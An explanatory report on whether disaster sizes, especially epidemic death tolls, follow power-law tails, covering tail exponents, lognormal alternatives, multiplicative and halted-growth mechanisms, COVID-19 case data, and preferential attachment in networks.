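# Power-law tails in the sizes of catastrophes: the mechanisms that could produce them and how far the evidence supports them

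## What a power-law tail is and why it matters for disaster risk

In many kinds of disaster, most events are small and a few account for most of the harm. For example, Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death, with roughly 138 million deaths, accounts for about two-fifths of the total. Without it, the mean falls to about 3 million.

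Someone who plans for epidemics, or insures against them, needs to estimate from a list like this how likely a larger event is. Counting past events doesn't help, because none on the list is larger than the Black Death. The analyst has to assume some shape for the distribution of large sizes and extend it past the data. A power law is one candidate, and the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on whether it is the right one.

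### The tail exponent

Let the size x of an event be its total number of deaths (area burned or energy released would do as well), and let the survival function S(x) be the probability that an event is larger than x. A distribution has a power-law tail if, for large x,

S(x) ≈ C·x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α, the tail exponent, sets how fast the probability falls. A small α means a slow fall, and so a greater chance of very large events.

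*Scale-free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact definition of a power-law tail: S(x) = ℓ(x)·x^(−α), where ℓ is a "slowly varying" function, meaning that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed t > 0. Constants and logarithms both qualify. This definition constrains the distribution only for large x, so it can have any shape below any finite size. In practice, analysts choose a threshold, u, and fit the power law only to events above it.

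Suppose an epidemic has already killed 200,000 people. If the power law holds from 200,000 deaths upwards, the chance that the epidemic goes on to kill more than 20 million is S(20 million)/S(200,000). The constant cancels, leaving 100^(−α). Cirillo and Taleb's fit to their list corresponds to α ≈ 0.62, which gives a chance of about 6%. With α = 1.5, the chance is 0.1%. Neither value is unusual. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, puts most power laws found in nature between 1 and 2 on this scale, and some below 1.

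The gap widens at higher death tolls. Starting again from 200,000 deaths, the chance of reaching a billion is about 1 in 200 with α = 0.62 and about 1 in 350,000 with α = 1.5.

Papers use at least three conventions for the exponent, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. In this report, α is always the exponent of the survival function. Many physicists instead quote the exponent of the probability density, the curve that a histogram approximates. The density is the slope of the survival function with its sign reversed, so it falls as x^(−(1+α)) and its exponent is 1 + α. Newman writes α for this density exponent, while Voitalov and colleagues call it γ. Cirillo and Taleb, like most writers on extreme-value theory (the statistics of very large observations), use the tail index ξ = 1/α, so a larger ξ means a fatter tail.

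Newman's exponent for wars is easy to misread. He estimated it at 1.80 for 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measuring each war by battle deaths relative to the combined population of the countries involved. That is a density exponent, so α = 0.80. The table gives the three possible readings of "1.8".

| What the reported 1.8 is | α | Chance that an event past u also passes 100u |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index ξ | 0.56 | 7.7% |
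| Density exponent | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| Survival exponent | 1.8 | 0.025% |

A reader who takes Newman's number for a survival exponent will understate the chance of a hundredfold larger war by a factor of 100.

### Scale invariance and missing averages

Under a given power law, the 6% in the epidemic example depends only on the ratio of the two sizes, so an epidemic that has passed 20 million deaths also has a 6% chance of passing 2 billion. This property, scale invariance, means that S(bx)/S(x) = b^(−α) for any starting size x. Most other distributions lack it. With an exponential distribution, for example, the chance that an event doubles in size shrinks as the event grows.

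Newman proves that only power laws are exactly scale-free, meaning that a change of scale only multiplies the curve by a constant, or p(bx) = g(b)·p(x) for every b. Setting x = 1 gives g(b) = p(b)/p(1). Substituting this back, differentiating with respect to b and setting b = 1 gives x·p′(x) = k·p(x) for some constant k. The only solutions are power laws. If disaster sizes follow a pure power law, there is no typical size for a large event and no size beyond which an event becomes less likely to keep growing.

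A power-law tail can make the mean infinite. Events between x and 10x occur with a frequency proportional to x^(−α) and have sizes proportional to x, so their contribution to the mean is proportional to x^(1−α). With α = 1.5, each tenfold band of sizes contributes about a third as much as the band below it, so the mean is finite, but with α = 0.62 each band contributes about 2.4 times as much as the one below, and the sum grows without limit. The mean is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. The same argument for squared sizes, with x^(2−α), shows that the variance is infinite whenever α is 2 or less. The average of x^p is finite only if α is greater than p.

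An infinite mean for deaths describes how the average of a list of events behaves while death tolls are still far below their upper limit. The true mean is finite, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. When α is below 1, the largest event in a list of n events typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α), and so does the sum of the list. With α = 0.62, a record ten times longer typically has a largest event about 40 times bigger and an average about four times bigger. As long as the upper limit is far away, the average does not settle on a fixed value as the record grows. It mostly reflects how long people have been keeping records and whether the worst event so far happened to fall within them.

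The problem is milder when α is between 1 and 2. The mean exists, but the sample average approaches it slowly, and the usual standard error is unreliable because it assumes a finite variance. With α = 1.5, a hundred times more data cuts the typical error by a factor of about 5, compared with 10 if the variance were finite.

The same formula implies that a small share of events causes much of the harm. With α = 1.5, the largest 1% of events account for about 22% of all deaths. With α at 1 or below, their share approaches 100% as the record lengthens. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, concludes that for pandemics nobody should base risk decisions on an expected average or a point estimate unless there is a real reason to think the case at hand is different. That seems right if α is below 1.

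### Heavy tails that are not power laws

Statisticians sort distributions with large extremes into nested classes. The widest is the heavy-tailed distributions, whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential. Within it are the long-tailed distributions, for which a loss that exceeds a very high threshold will almost certainly exceed it by any fixed amount. If epidemic deaths are long-tailed, for example, an epidemic that has already killed an enormous number of people will almost certainly kill another thousand. Within those are the subexponential distributions. When the sum of two independent subexponential losses is huge, it is nearly always because one of them is huge, so an insurer facing such losses should expect a ruinous decade to contain one ruinous event rather than a run of bad ones. Fat-tailed distributions, which have a power-law tail, are a smaller class within the subexponential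 ones.

Every fat-tailed, or power-law-tailed, distribution is heavy-tailed, but evidence of a heavy tail is not evidence of a power law, as Corral (2020) points out in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*. Corral, like Cirillo and Taleb, uses "fat-tailed" for power laws with any positive α, whereas Maleki Almani (2025), in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics*, uses it only for those with α below 2.

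The lognormal distribution, in which a quantity's logarithm is normally distributed, is the standard example of a heavy tail that is not fat. Its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite, and extreme-value theory assigns it ξ = 0, whereas every fat-tailed distribution has a positive ξ. Yet over a limited range it can closely resemble a power law. Corral describes it as a sort of power law whose exponent increases with size, and the increase is slow when the logarithms are widely spread.

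He fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics, and his parameters allow a direct comparison with the earlier example:

| Chance of passing the larger size, given the smaller | Power law, α = 0.62 | Corral's lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 to 20 million deaths | 6% | 12% |
| 20 million to 2 billion deaths | 6% | 3% |
| 200,000 to 2 billion deaths | 0.33% | 0.37% |

Under a power law, a disaster that has reached a given size has the same chance of doubling whatever that size is, whereas under a lognormal the chance falls as size grows. But the lognormal starts out higher, and the two are still almost level at 2 billion deaths, about a quarter of the world's population. The power law overtakes it at about 2.7 billion deaths, and at 7.7 billion, the whole world population in 2020, gives a chance about one and a half times as large. "Fat-tailed" describes how a distribution behaves as size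 goes to infinity, so the label alone does not show which model gives the higher chance at the sizes in question. Whether the power law is the cautious choice, as people sometimes suggest, depends on its exponent, the rival model and the size of disaster one is worried about.

### Pattern, distribution and mechanism

Arguments about power laws in disasters often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

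One claim is that the data look straight on a log-log plot. If S(x), the fraction of events larger than x, follows a power law, then log S(x) = log C − α·log x, which is a straight line with slope −α. Analysts therefore plot S(x) against x on logarithmic axes and look for a line. This is a reasonable first step. A tail that clearly bends downward on such a plot, but bends upward when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, is fatter than an exponential and thinner than a power law, as *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) explains. A straight line proves much less than a bend does. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a widely used guide to fitting, calls straightness "a necessary but by no means sufficient condition" for a power law.

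For example, 25 of the 72 epidemics in the record killed more than 200,000 people, and their death tolls span a little under three orders of magnitude. The slope of Corral's lognormal density on a log-log plot steepens by only about 0.18 per order of magnitude, or about half a unit over the whole range, which is too little to detect reliably in 25 scattered points.

A stronger claim is that the distribution that produced the data has a power-law tail, including at sizes not yet observed. Voitalov and colleagues argue that no statistical test can establish this in full generality, because for any finite sample size, infinitely many distributions with power-law tails would produce samples that do not look like power laws, and infinitely many distributions without them would produce samples that do. Data can support the narrower claim that a power law describes sizes between the threshold and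 the largest observed event, and does so better than named alternatives such as the lognormal. That is often worth knowing, but it is not direct evidence about larger events.

The third claim is that a particular mechanism produced the tail, such as sizes compounding or the system sitting near a critical point. Newman reviews several quite different mechanisms that all produce power laws, so finding a power law does not identify the mechanism. Physics World's *Pondering the power law* reported on a 2012 *Science* article in which Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter complained that many power-law studies have poor statistics and also explain little about how the system works.

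The epidemic papers separate these claims better than most. Cirillo and Taleb argue for a power-law tail and leave its possible causes to separate research. Corral, by contrast, finds it reasonable on theoretical grounds that epidemic sizes are fat-tailed, but finds that the record does not show it. He adds that the theory does not strengthen the record. I think he is right about this, because a plausible mechanism can justify a prior expectation but should not also count as an observation.

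Although the data can be fitted without a mechanism, a mechanism matters mainly because decisions concern disasters larger than any in the data. Estimating the risk of a billion deaths means extending the fitted line by a factor of seven beyond the Black Death, and only a few points determine its slope. A 2012 post about power laws on the blog Three-Toed Sloth argued that mega-disaster scenarios depend on whether the tail is a pure power law, so weak support for the power law means weak evidence for the scenario.

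A mechanism supplies some of the missing information. It may predict the exponent, and analysts can then test the mechanism against the fitted value. It identifies what would end the power law, such as a shortage of people left to infect or forest left to burn. It also helps show whether old events are a guide to new ones. This is a serious question for epidemics because, as Corral notes, medieval and modern outbreaks spread differently and meet different countermeasures, so the historical list mixes several distributions. Finally, a mechanism depends on conditions that analysts can often check on small events, which are plentiful. For epidemics, they can measure how many people each infected person infects.

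## Checking whether size grows by compounding

Many quantities grow by a multiplicative process, in which each step multiplies the current size by a random factor. An epidemic that doubles in a week, for example, adds ten cases if it began the week with ten, and a million if it began with a million. An unmodified multiplicative process produces a lognormal distribution, but fairly small changes to it produce a power law instead. Epidemiologists can often check on ordinary outbreaks whether those changes apply. Below, size means total deaths or total cases, which have the same α if a fixed share of cases die.

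### A product of many factors

Let a quantity start at X₀, and let step j multiply it by a random factor F_j that does not depend on the current size. After n steps,

X_n = X₀·F₁·F₂·…·F_n

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln X_n = ln X₀ + ln F₁ + ln F₂ + … + ln F_n

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms with the same distribution and a finite variance is close to normal. So ln X_n is close to normal, and X_n is close to lognormal. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2001) traces this argument to the economist Gibrat around 1930, and an equivalent process to Kapteyn in 1903. Each step adds to the variance of the logarithm, so the distribution keeps widening and never settles into a stable shape.

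Epidemic deaths can be written as a product too:

deaths = people exposed per week × attack rate × fatality rate × weeks

The attack rate is the share of exposed people who catch the disease, and the fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. If a million people are exposed each week for 20 weeks, with an attack rate of 5% and a fatality rate of 1%, 10,000 people die. If all four factors are five times larger, the death toll is 625 times larger, or about 6 million. On this account, the worst epidemics are those in which several factors are moderately bad at once.

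The spread this needs is plausible. In the lognormal that Corral fitted to the historical epidemics, the natural logarithm of deaths has a standard deviation of 3.6. If deaths were the product of four independent and equally variable factors, the logarithm of each factor would need a standard deviation of 1.8, so each would typically vary about sixfold in either direction.

However, the product is a weak argument about the tail. It has only four factors, and the central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution much better than its extremes. Attack and fatality rates cannot exceed 100%, which thins the far tail. The factors are also unlikely to be independent, since an epidemic that lasts longer usually reaches more people. If every pair of logarithms had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their sum would be about 1.6 times what independence implies.

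A single fat-tailed factor can also make the whole product fat-tailed. Suppose the number of people exposed follows a power law, as city populations roughly do, and the other factors are independent of it and have thinner tails. Then deaths have a power-law tail with the same α as exposure. So the product argument makes the lognormal a sensible default for most epidemics, but doesn't establish whether the largest ones follow it.

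### A floor that stops sizes shrinking

Mitzenmacher uses a model of incomes, proposed by the economist Champernowne in 1953, to show how little separates the lognormal distribution from the power law. The model divides incomes above some minimum into classes, with the top of each class the same multiple of its bottom. Moving up or down between classes multiplies a person's income by a random factor, but nobody can fall below the minimum.

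For example, suppose each class covers a doubling of income, and each year a person moves up one class with probability 1/3 or down one with probability 2/3. People in the bottom class stay there instead of moving down. In equilibrium, the number of people moving up from a class equals the number moving down from the class above, so each class holds half as many people as the one below. The chance that an income exceeds 2^k times the minimum is therefore 2^(−k), which is a power law with α = 1. Without the floor, the same moves give a lognormal whose median keeps falling towards zero.

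The general conditions come from Sornette and Cont, in *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero*. The average of ln F must be negative, so that sizes tend to shrink, and something must keep them from becoming too small. They picture the logarithm of size as a random walk that drifts to the left and keeps bouncing off a wall. The walk settles into a distribution that falls exponentially with distance from the wall, and an exponential distribution of ln x is a power law in x. The exponent is the positive solution of

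E[F^α] = 1

where E means the average. In the income example, (1/3)·2 + (2/3)·(1/2) = 1, so α = 1 as before. If the average of ln F is positive, the walk leaves the wall behind and the lognormal returns. Even when it is negative, the power law takes time to form. At any finite time it holds only up to some size, beyond which the tail is lognormal, because the walk has not yet had time to get further.

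Kumamoto and Kamihigashi (2018), in *Power Laws in Stochastic Processes for Social Phenomena*, derive the exponent when growth is continuous and noisy. The probability that a size exceeds x falls as x^(−α) in the tail, with α = 1 − 2μ/σ², where μ is the growth rate of the average size and σ² is the variance of log growth per unit of time. If the average size is constant, α is 1. The tail is thinner when the average shrinks faster relative to σ².

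A hard floor isn't necessary. In a Kesten process, named after the mathematician Harry Kesten, a small random amount arrives at every step:

X_(t+1) = F_t·X_t + b_t

The additions keep the size away from zero. Sornette and Cont simulated a case in which the multiplier F was equally likely to take any value between 0.48 and 1.48, and the addition b any value between 0 and 1. The multiplier averages 0.98 and never exceeds 1.48, yet rare runs of growth give the size a power-law tail with α ≈ 1.47. A light-tailed multiplier is therefore enough to produce a fat tail, as *The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe* (2024) stresses.

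An epidemic has no floor, because an outbreak ends when it reaches zero cases. But the total number of cases in an outbreak can fit Kesten's equation. Suppose one case starts the outbreak and cases multiply by a factor F in the first week. The total is then T = 1 + F·T′, where T′ is the number of cases that each second-week case eventually leads to, counting itself. T′ has the same distribution as T, so this is a Kesten process with b = 1. If weekly factors are independent and tend to be below 1 but sometimes exceed it, the totals of many outbreaks have a power-law tail. If cases double in a third of weeks and halve in the rest, weekly cases have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever reaching 1,024 times their starting number.

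Kesten's mechanism requires the growth factor F to vary as much in large outbreaks as in small ones. Independent variation between cases can't produce this, because it averages out as the number of cases grows. If each case independently causes either no new cases or two, with equal probability, F has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 cases and 0.001 with a million. Sornette and Cont identify this averaging as the reason why ordinary branching processes, in which cases vary independently, give a power law only at a critical value. Kesten's mechanism therefore needs shocks that affect every case together, such as a cold spell, a school holiday or a new variant. Epidemics do face such shocks, but the effects often last for months, which makes the tail fatter than a calculation from independent weekly factors would give.

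### Growth halted at a random time

Large epidemics mostly look more like fast growth that eventually stops than like a process that tends to shrink but sometimes grows for a while by chance. Fast growth that stops leads to a power law more directly.

Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and grows exponentially at rate g, so that its size after t days is e^(gt). Suppose also that, however long the outbreak has been growing, the chance that growth ends in the next short interval is a constant δ times the length of that interval. The chance that growth lasts longer than t days is then e^(−δt).

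The outbreak ends up larger than x only if growth lasts longer than the time needed to reach x. Solving e^(gt) = x gives t = ln(x)/g. Therefore

S(x) = e^(−δ·ln(x)/g) = x^(−δ/g)

This is a power law over the whole range, with α = δ/g. *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002) offers this mechanism as a simple reason why power laws are so common. The Yule process, a model of how species accumulate in genera, is a special case.

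The table uses δ = 0.1 per day, or roughly a 10% daily chance that growth ends.

| Cases double every | g per day | α | Days to grow a hundredfold | Chance of growing a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.231 | 0.43 | 20 | 14% |
| 7 days | 0.099 | 1.01 | 47 | 1% |
| 14 days | 0.050 | 2.02 | 93 | 0.009% |

(If the 10% chance comes once a day instead of continuously, δ is 0.105 and the first two exponents become 0.46 and 1.06.) Shortening the doubling time from a week to three days moves the tail from about the point where its mean becomes infinite to well past it.

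The exponent α equals 1.44 divided by the average number of times an outbreak doubles before it stops growing. The α of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb fitted implies that an epidemic past the threshold doubles 2.3 more times on average.

Irregular growth can also produce a power-law tail. If the size is multiplied by a random factor G each day, and growth ends each day with probability p, the exponent α satisfies (1 − p)·E[G^α] = 1. This is the condition for a floor, with an extra factor for stopping. Ordinary noise has little effect on α. With a three-day doubling time, random daily variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logarithm lowers α from 0.43 to 0.42. Reed and Hughes also treat a branching process halted by an outside cause. With a reproduction number R above 1 and a probability p of halting in each generation, α = −ln(1 − p)/ln R, apart from small ripples in the tail. If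 R is 2 and p is 30%, α is about 0.5.

### Randomness in the growth rate

Outbreaks that all grow for the same length of time can also have a power-law tail if they grow at different rates. Taleb writes the size as X = e^ρ, where ρ is the growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. If ρ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, then X follows a power law with exponent α. The algebra is the same as for halted growth, where ln X also has an exponential distribution, but because of the duration rather than the rate.

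Taleb illustrates the difference between rate and outcome with a million random draws of the growth rate ρ, using α = 0.5. The growth rates had a kurtosis, a measure of how far extreme values dominate, of 9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The outcomes had a kurtosis of about a million, which is roughly the most that a million draws can give, and a single draw accounted for nearly all of it.

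A small error in the growth rate can therefore become a large error in the forecast death toll. After 60 days, an epidemic that grows at a continuous rate of 22% a day is 3.3 times larger than one that grows at 20%. An analyst may find that a model matches growth rates well and still have almost no idea of the final size.

Taleb's argument is circular as evidence that pandemics have a power-law tail, because it starts from his and Cirillo's finding that deaths follow a power law and deduces that growth rates must be exponentially distributed. Deriving the power law from the growth rates would require separate evidence about their distribution. Knowing that they are thin-tailed is not enough, because a normally distributed ρ is also thin-tailed but gives a lognormal outcome. If there is a highest possible rate, the power law stops at the size that rate would produce.

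### Whether epidemics stop at a constant rate

In the halted-growth model, the slope of the tail at any size is δ/g for outbreaks of that size. The tail is a power law only over the range of sizes where this ratio is constant.

A fixed duration breaks the condition. If every outbreak lasted exactly 60 days and grew at the same rate, all would end at the same size, and with random daily growth their sizes would be lognormal. Durations that cluster around an average have a similar effect. Suppose cases double every three days and outbreak durations are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 days and a standard deviation of 10. About 2.3% of outbreaks would then exceed 100 times the typical size. Of those, only about 0.15% would exceed 10,000 times the typical size, whereas under a power law 2.3% would. Seasonal diseases probably behave more like this, since warm weather tends to end a winter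 wave at roughly the same time each year.

A response that tightens as deaths rise also bends the tail downward, and the amount of bending depends on how the response scales with deaths. Suppose deaths double every three days, and the stopping rate is 0.1 per day at 1,000 deaths and rises by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in deaths. The local exponent then rises from 0.43 at 1,000 deaths to 1.3 at 10 million. An epidemic that has reached 1,000 deaths has about a 0.03% chance of reaching 10 million, compared with 1.9% if the stopping rate had stayed at 0.1. The tail has the same curved shape as a lognormal.

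If the stopping rate instead rises in proportion to the number of deaths, the tail eventually falls exponentially. If the rate rises by 0.1 per day for every 100,000 deaths, the exponential fall begins at around 230,000 deaths.

Saturation lowers g. As an epidemic runs out of people to infect, for example, δ/g rises without limit. When α is small, this has little effect on the tail until events approach the maximum size. If g falls linearly with size, reaching zero at the maximum, and α starts at 0.43, the chance of passing half the maximum is still about three-quarters of what the pure power law gives.

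Small outbreaks violate the condition in the other direction because they can die out by chance. This quickly becomes unlikely as cases increase. If one case's chain of infections has a 50% chance of dying out, ten independent chains have a 0.1% chance of all doing so. If large epidemics stop at a constant rate, the cause must therefore come from outside and act on all the cases at once.

Growth and stopping rates can be related. If authorities respond twice as fast to a disease that spreads twice as fast, δ/g is unchanged and so is the tail. But if the ratio differs between epidemics, the far tail depends on the outbreaks that grow fast and stop slowly, which may be a small minority. Suppose half of all outbreaks double every three days and half every seven, and all stop at a rate of 0.1 per day. About 99.5% of the outbreaks that grow ten-thousandfold are then of the faster kind, so the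 far tail has α = 0.43, even though half of all outbreaks have an α of 1. An analyst who averaged growth and stopping rates over all small outbreaks would predict too thin a tail.

Fire agencies keep long records, so forest fires allow a direct test of whether the ratio δ/g is constant. Reed and McKelvey's *Power-law behaviour and parametric models for the size-distribution of forest fires* calls this the "extinguishment growth rate ratio" and shows that a constant ratio leads to a power law. The ratio did not appear to be constant in their records from six regions of North America, where a simple power law could not describe fires of all sizes. A four-parameter model with competing hazards fitted best overall.

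The growth must also be exponential. Cumming (1999), in *Parametric models of the fire-size distribution*, found that the durations of wildfires in Alberta between 1980 and 1998 appeared to be exponentially distributed, as the mechanism requires. The sizes of fires above 2.5 hectares also passed standard tests for a power law, but in simulations the fitted distribution would have seriously over-predicted large fires unless given an upper bound. Cumming reports that fire size was related to duration by a power law, which may be part of the reason, because exponential durations then give a size distribution whose tail falls faster than any power law. The same applies to an epidemic that spreads outwards from village to village at a steady speed, since its cases grow roughly with the square of time.

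### COVID-19 across counties and countries

The most detailed test on an epidemic is Beare and Toda's *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19* (2020). It uses the *New York Times* counts of confirmed cases in US counties up to 31 March 2020, when 2,121 of 3,243 counties had reported at least one. Size is a county's cumulative confirmed cases. For the top 6% of counties, Beare and Toda estimated α at 0.930, with a standard error of 0.081.

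These outbreaks were still growing when the researchers measured them, but some had started earlier than others. If the number of infected counties doubles every week, then at any date half of them were first infected in the past week, a quarter in the week before, and so on. The outbreaks' ages then have an exponential distribution, and the mathematics of halted growth applies with age in place of duration.

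Beare and Toda checked whether growth depended on size. For each day from 3 to 30 March, they regressed counties' growth over the next day on their case count, their growth the day before and the time since their first case. All three coefficients were close to zero, and cases grew by about 18% a day on average. The outbreaks' ages fitted the model less well. Nearly two-thirds of counties already had cases, so fewer new outbreaks were starting, and the distribution of ages had a hump. Among the oldest outbreaks, though, the number still fell by about 17.5% for each extra day of age, and only that end of the distribution determines the exponent. Combining this rate with the observed spread of daily growth rates gave a predicted α of 0.936.

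The match with 0.930 is closer than the standard error would lead one to expect. The two figures are also less independent than they look, because a county's case count is the product of its own daily growth factors. The test does support the claim that compounding at rates unrelated to size, from unequal starting dates, was enough to produce the tail. The very high counts in a few counties needed no special explanation, except perhaps in New York City, which had more cases than the model predicted.

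Blasius (2020), in *Power-law distribution in the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases*, explained the pattern in the same way, with α equal to the rate at which the virus reached new places divided by the growth rate within each place. For countries, he put these rates at 0.03 and 0.2 per day, which gives α = 0.15, close to his fitted value of 0.14. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A single spreading rate describes countries' first cases badly, because they came in two waves, with almost none in the first three weeks of February. Growth rates also differed between countries and fell over time, as Blasius acknowledges.

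Blasius's maximum-likelihood fit to US counties, on the same date that Beare and Toda used, corresponds to α ≈ 0.49, about half their figure. The counts are nearly the same, but Blasius fitted counties of every size, and Beare and Toda only the largest. Neither exponent describes the whole distribution. A lognormal would give an exponent that rises with size, and so would Beare and Toda's own model, because the hump in the ages leaves a power law only in the upper tail.

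Both studies also describe an epidemic in its first weeks. At the end of March 2020, confirmed cases were less than 0.06% of the US population, so saturation had not begun, and control measures were only starting to have an effect. The power law came from comparing places that the virus had reached at different times. The exponent for the final tolls of finished epidemics would depend on how growth ended, which data from the first weeks cannot show.

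## Preferential attachment: growth in proportion to existing size

The spread of COVID-19 across US counties can also be described one case at a time. If every infected person is equally likely to cause the next infection, a county with 1,000 current cases is ten times as likely to gain the next case as a county with 100. Network scientists call this preferential attachment, in which each new unit joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size. This mechanism has little bearing on a list of separate epidemics, but it may explain the structure of the networks through which epidemics spread. Below, size means the number of members in a group or the number of links a person or place has in a network.

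### Simon's model and the Barabási–Albert network

Herbert Simon proposed the standard model in 1955 to explain, among other things, word frequencies and city sizes. Units arrive one at a time. With probability p, a new unit starts a new group. Otherwise it joins an existing group, with probability proportional to that group's size. For cities, the units are people and p is the share who start a new town.

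After t arrivals, the groups contain t units in total, so a group of size k gains the next unit with probability (1 − p)·k/t. Ignoring random fluctuations,

dk/dt = (1 − p)·k/t

A group that started at arrival number s with one member has therefore grown to (t/s)^(1−p). This is larger than x if s is below t·x^(−1/(1−p)). Groups start at a steady rate, so s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and t, and

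S(x) = x^(−1/(1−p))

So α = 1/(1 − p). If a tenth of arrivals start new groups, α is 1.11, and if half do, it is 2. The exponent is always above 1, because the average group has 1/p members, which is finite. Simon's model therefore cannot produce the 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemic deaths. Kumamoto and Kamihigashi keep the random fluctuations in the calculation and get the same formula for α.

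Barabási and Albert applied the idea to networks in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). Their network starts with a few nodes. At each step, a new node links to m existing nodes, choosing each with probability proportional to its degree (the number of links it already has). Every new link joins the new node to an old one, so half of all new link ends go to new nodes. This is Simon's model with p = 1/2, and α = 2 for any m. Network scientists call a network scale-free if its degrees follow a power law.

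The real networks that Barabási and Albert examined did not all have this exponent. Their estimates correspond to α ≈ 1.3 for links between film actors who had appeared together and 1.1 for links to web pages. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, showed that the mechanism can produce any α above 1 if attraction is proportional to degree only at large degrees, with the value depending on the attraction at small degrees. A match between the model and a fitted exponent is therefore weak evidence unless someone has separately measured the attraction at small degrees.

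### The Yule process as halted growth

Udny Yule's 1925 model describes the number of species in each genus. Every species splits in two at rate λs, and every genus produces a new genus at rate λg. A genus of age a has e^(λs·a) species on average. Because the number of genera grows exponentially, their ages have an exponential distribution with rate λg.

The math is the same as for halted exponential growth, with g = λs and δ = λg, so α = λg/λs. No genus stops growing, but its age at the time of the count replaces the duration of growth, as the age of each place's outbreak did in the COVID-19 counts.

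Simon's model is the same process as Yule's, with time measured by ln t instead of t. The number of groups then grows at rate 1 and each group grows at rate 1 − p, which again gives α = 1/(1 − p). Yule's two rates, however, can take any values. If groups grow faster than their number does, α is below 1, as it was for countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

### When the power law fails

The mechanism needs new groups to keep arriving. Barabási and Albert simulated a network with a fixed number of nodes and found a power law only at early times, and eventually every node linked to every other. They also simulated a growing network in which new nodes chose their links at random, and the number of links per node had an exponential tail.

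The groups must also grow at the same time, so that differences in age lead to differences in size, and old groups must keep attracting new members. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) lists weak ageing among the conditions for a power law.

The most fragile condition is that attraction be linear in size. Krapivsky and colleagues let the chance of gaining a link be proportional to k^b, where k is a node's degree, and found a power law only when b = 1. If b is below 1, the degrees follow a stretched exponential, with a tail that falls roughly as exp(−c·k^(1−b)) for some constant c. This tail is heavier than an exponential, but all its moments are finite. If b is above 1, a single node ends up linked to nearly every other.

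Small departures from linearity are hard to see in ordinary data but have a large effect on the tail. The table shows the results of their formula for a network in which each new node makes one link.

| Chance that a node has more than | b = 1 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 links | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 100 links | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 17,500 |
| 1,000 links | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 27 million |

Citation counts illustrate how hard it can be to distinguish a power law from other distributions. In a set of 783,339 scientific papers, the most cited had 8,904 citations. Krapivsky and colleagues found this maximum equally consistent with a power law with α ≈ 1.5 and a stretched exponential with b ≈ 0.86.

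### What in a disaster could grow this way

Separate historical epidemics do not meet the conditions. The Black Death and the 1918 influenza, for example, did not divide a common stream of new cases. Competition is not necessary, since Yule's genera grow independently, but those genera are still growing when the analyst counts them, so older ones tend to be larger. The epidemics on a historical list had already ended, and their sizes depend on how fast they grew and when they stopped, not on how early they began. The case for a power law therefore depends again on whether epidemics stop at a constant rate, and preferential attachment adds no further reason to expect a power law. The same applies to separate wars.

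The mechanism fits better within one epidemic. An infection's lineage is all the cases that descend from it. While the epidemic grows exponentially, the number of lineages and the size of each surviving lineage grow at the same rate, so α = 1. Krapivsky and Redner, in *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, found the same exponent for the number of nodes that descend from a given node. A more transmissible variant departs from proportional growth because its lineage gains more than its share of new cases. The exponent describes how an epidemic's cases divide among lineages, not how many cases there will be.

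Cities are a plausible example. If newcomers settle in proportion to population and few of them start new towns, α is slightly above 1. A city's population limits the size of a local outbreak, and a power law in the number of people exposed can produce a power law in deaths.

Transport hubs are a less convincing example. A new air route is more useful if it ends where many others begin, but airports have limited runway capacity, so their attraction probably stops rising with size. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) found not even weak evidence of a power law in any of the three airport networks they tested, or in 46 of the 49 road networks.

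Contact networks have received the most attention because a few people with very many contacts could change how a disease spreads. Whether these networks grow by preferential attachment depends on the type of contact. The hours in a day limit how many conversations a person can have, which suggests that the rate of gaining new conversational contacts rises less than proportionally with the number a person already has. For sexual contacts, the relationship may be closer to proportional.

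### The vanishing epidemic threshold

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied a disease that leaves no immunity. Each infected contact infects a healthy person at rate λ, and infected people recover at rate 1. Let Θ be the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected person. When infection is rare, a person with k contacts is infected with probability of about kλΘ. A link is also more likely to lead to someone with many contacts, in proportion to k. Averaging over links gives

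Θ = λΘ·⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

where the angle brackets mean averages over people. The disease therefore persists only if λ exceeds ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. The square appears because well-connected people are both more likely to catch the disease and able to pass it to more others. If α is 2 or less, ⟨k²⟩ is infinite in an infinite network and the threshold is zero, so even a very weakly infectious disease can persist.

Their simulations on Barabási–Albert networks of up to 8.5 million nodes, with three links per new node, showed no sign of a threshold. But the share of people infected was tiny when λ was small. Their formula, 2·e^(−1/(3λ)), gives about 7% for λ = 0.1 and 0.25% for λ = 0.05. If everyone had six contacts, the average in those networks, the disease would die out at any λ below 0.17.

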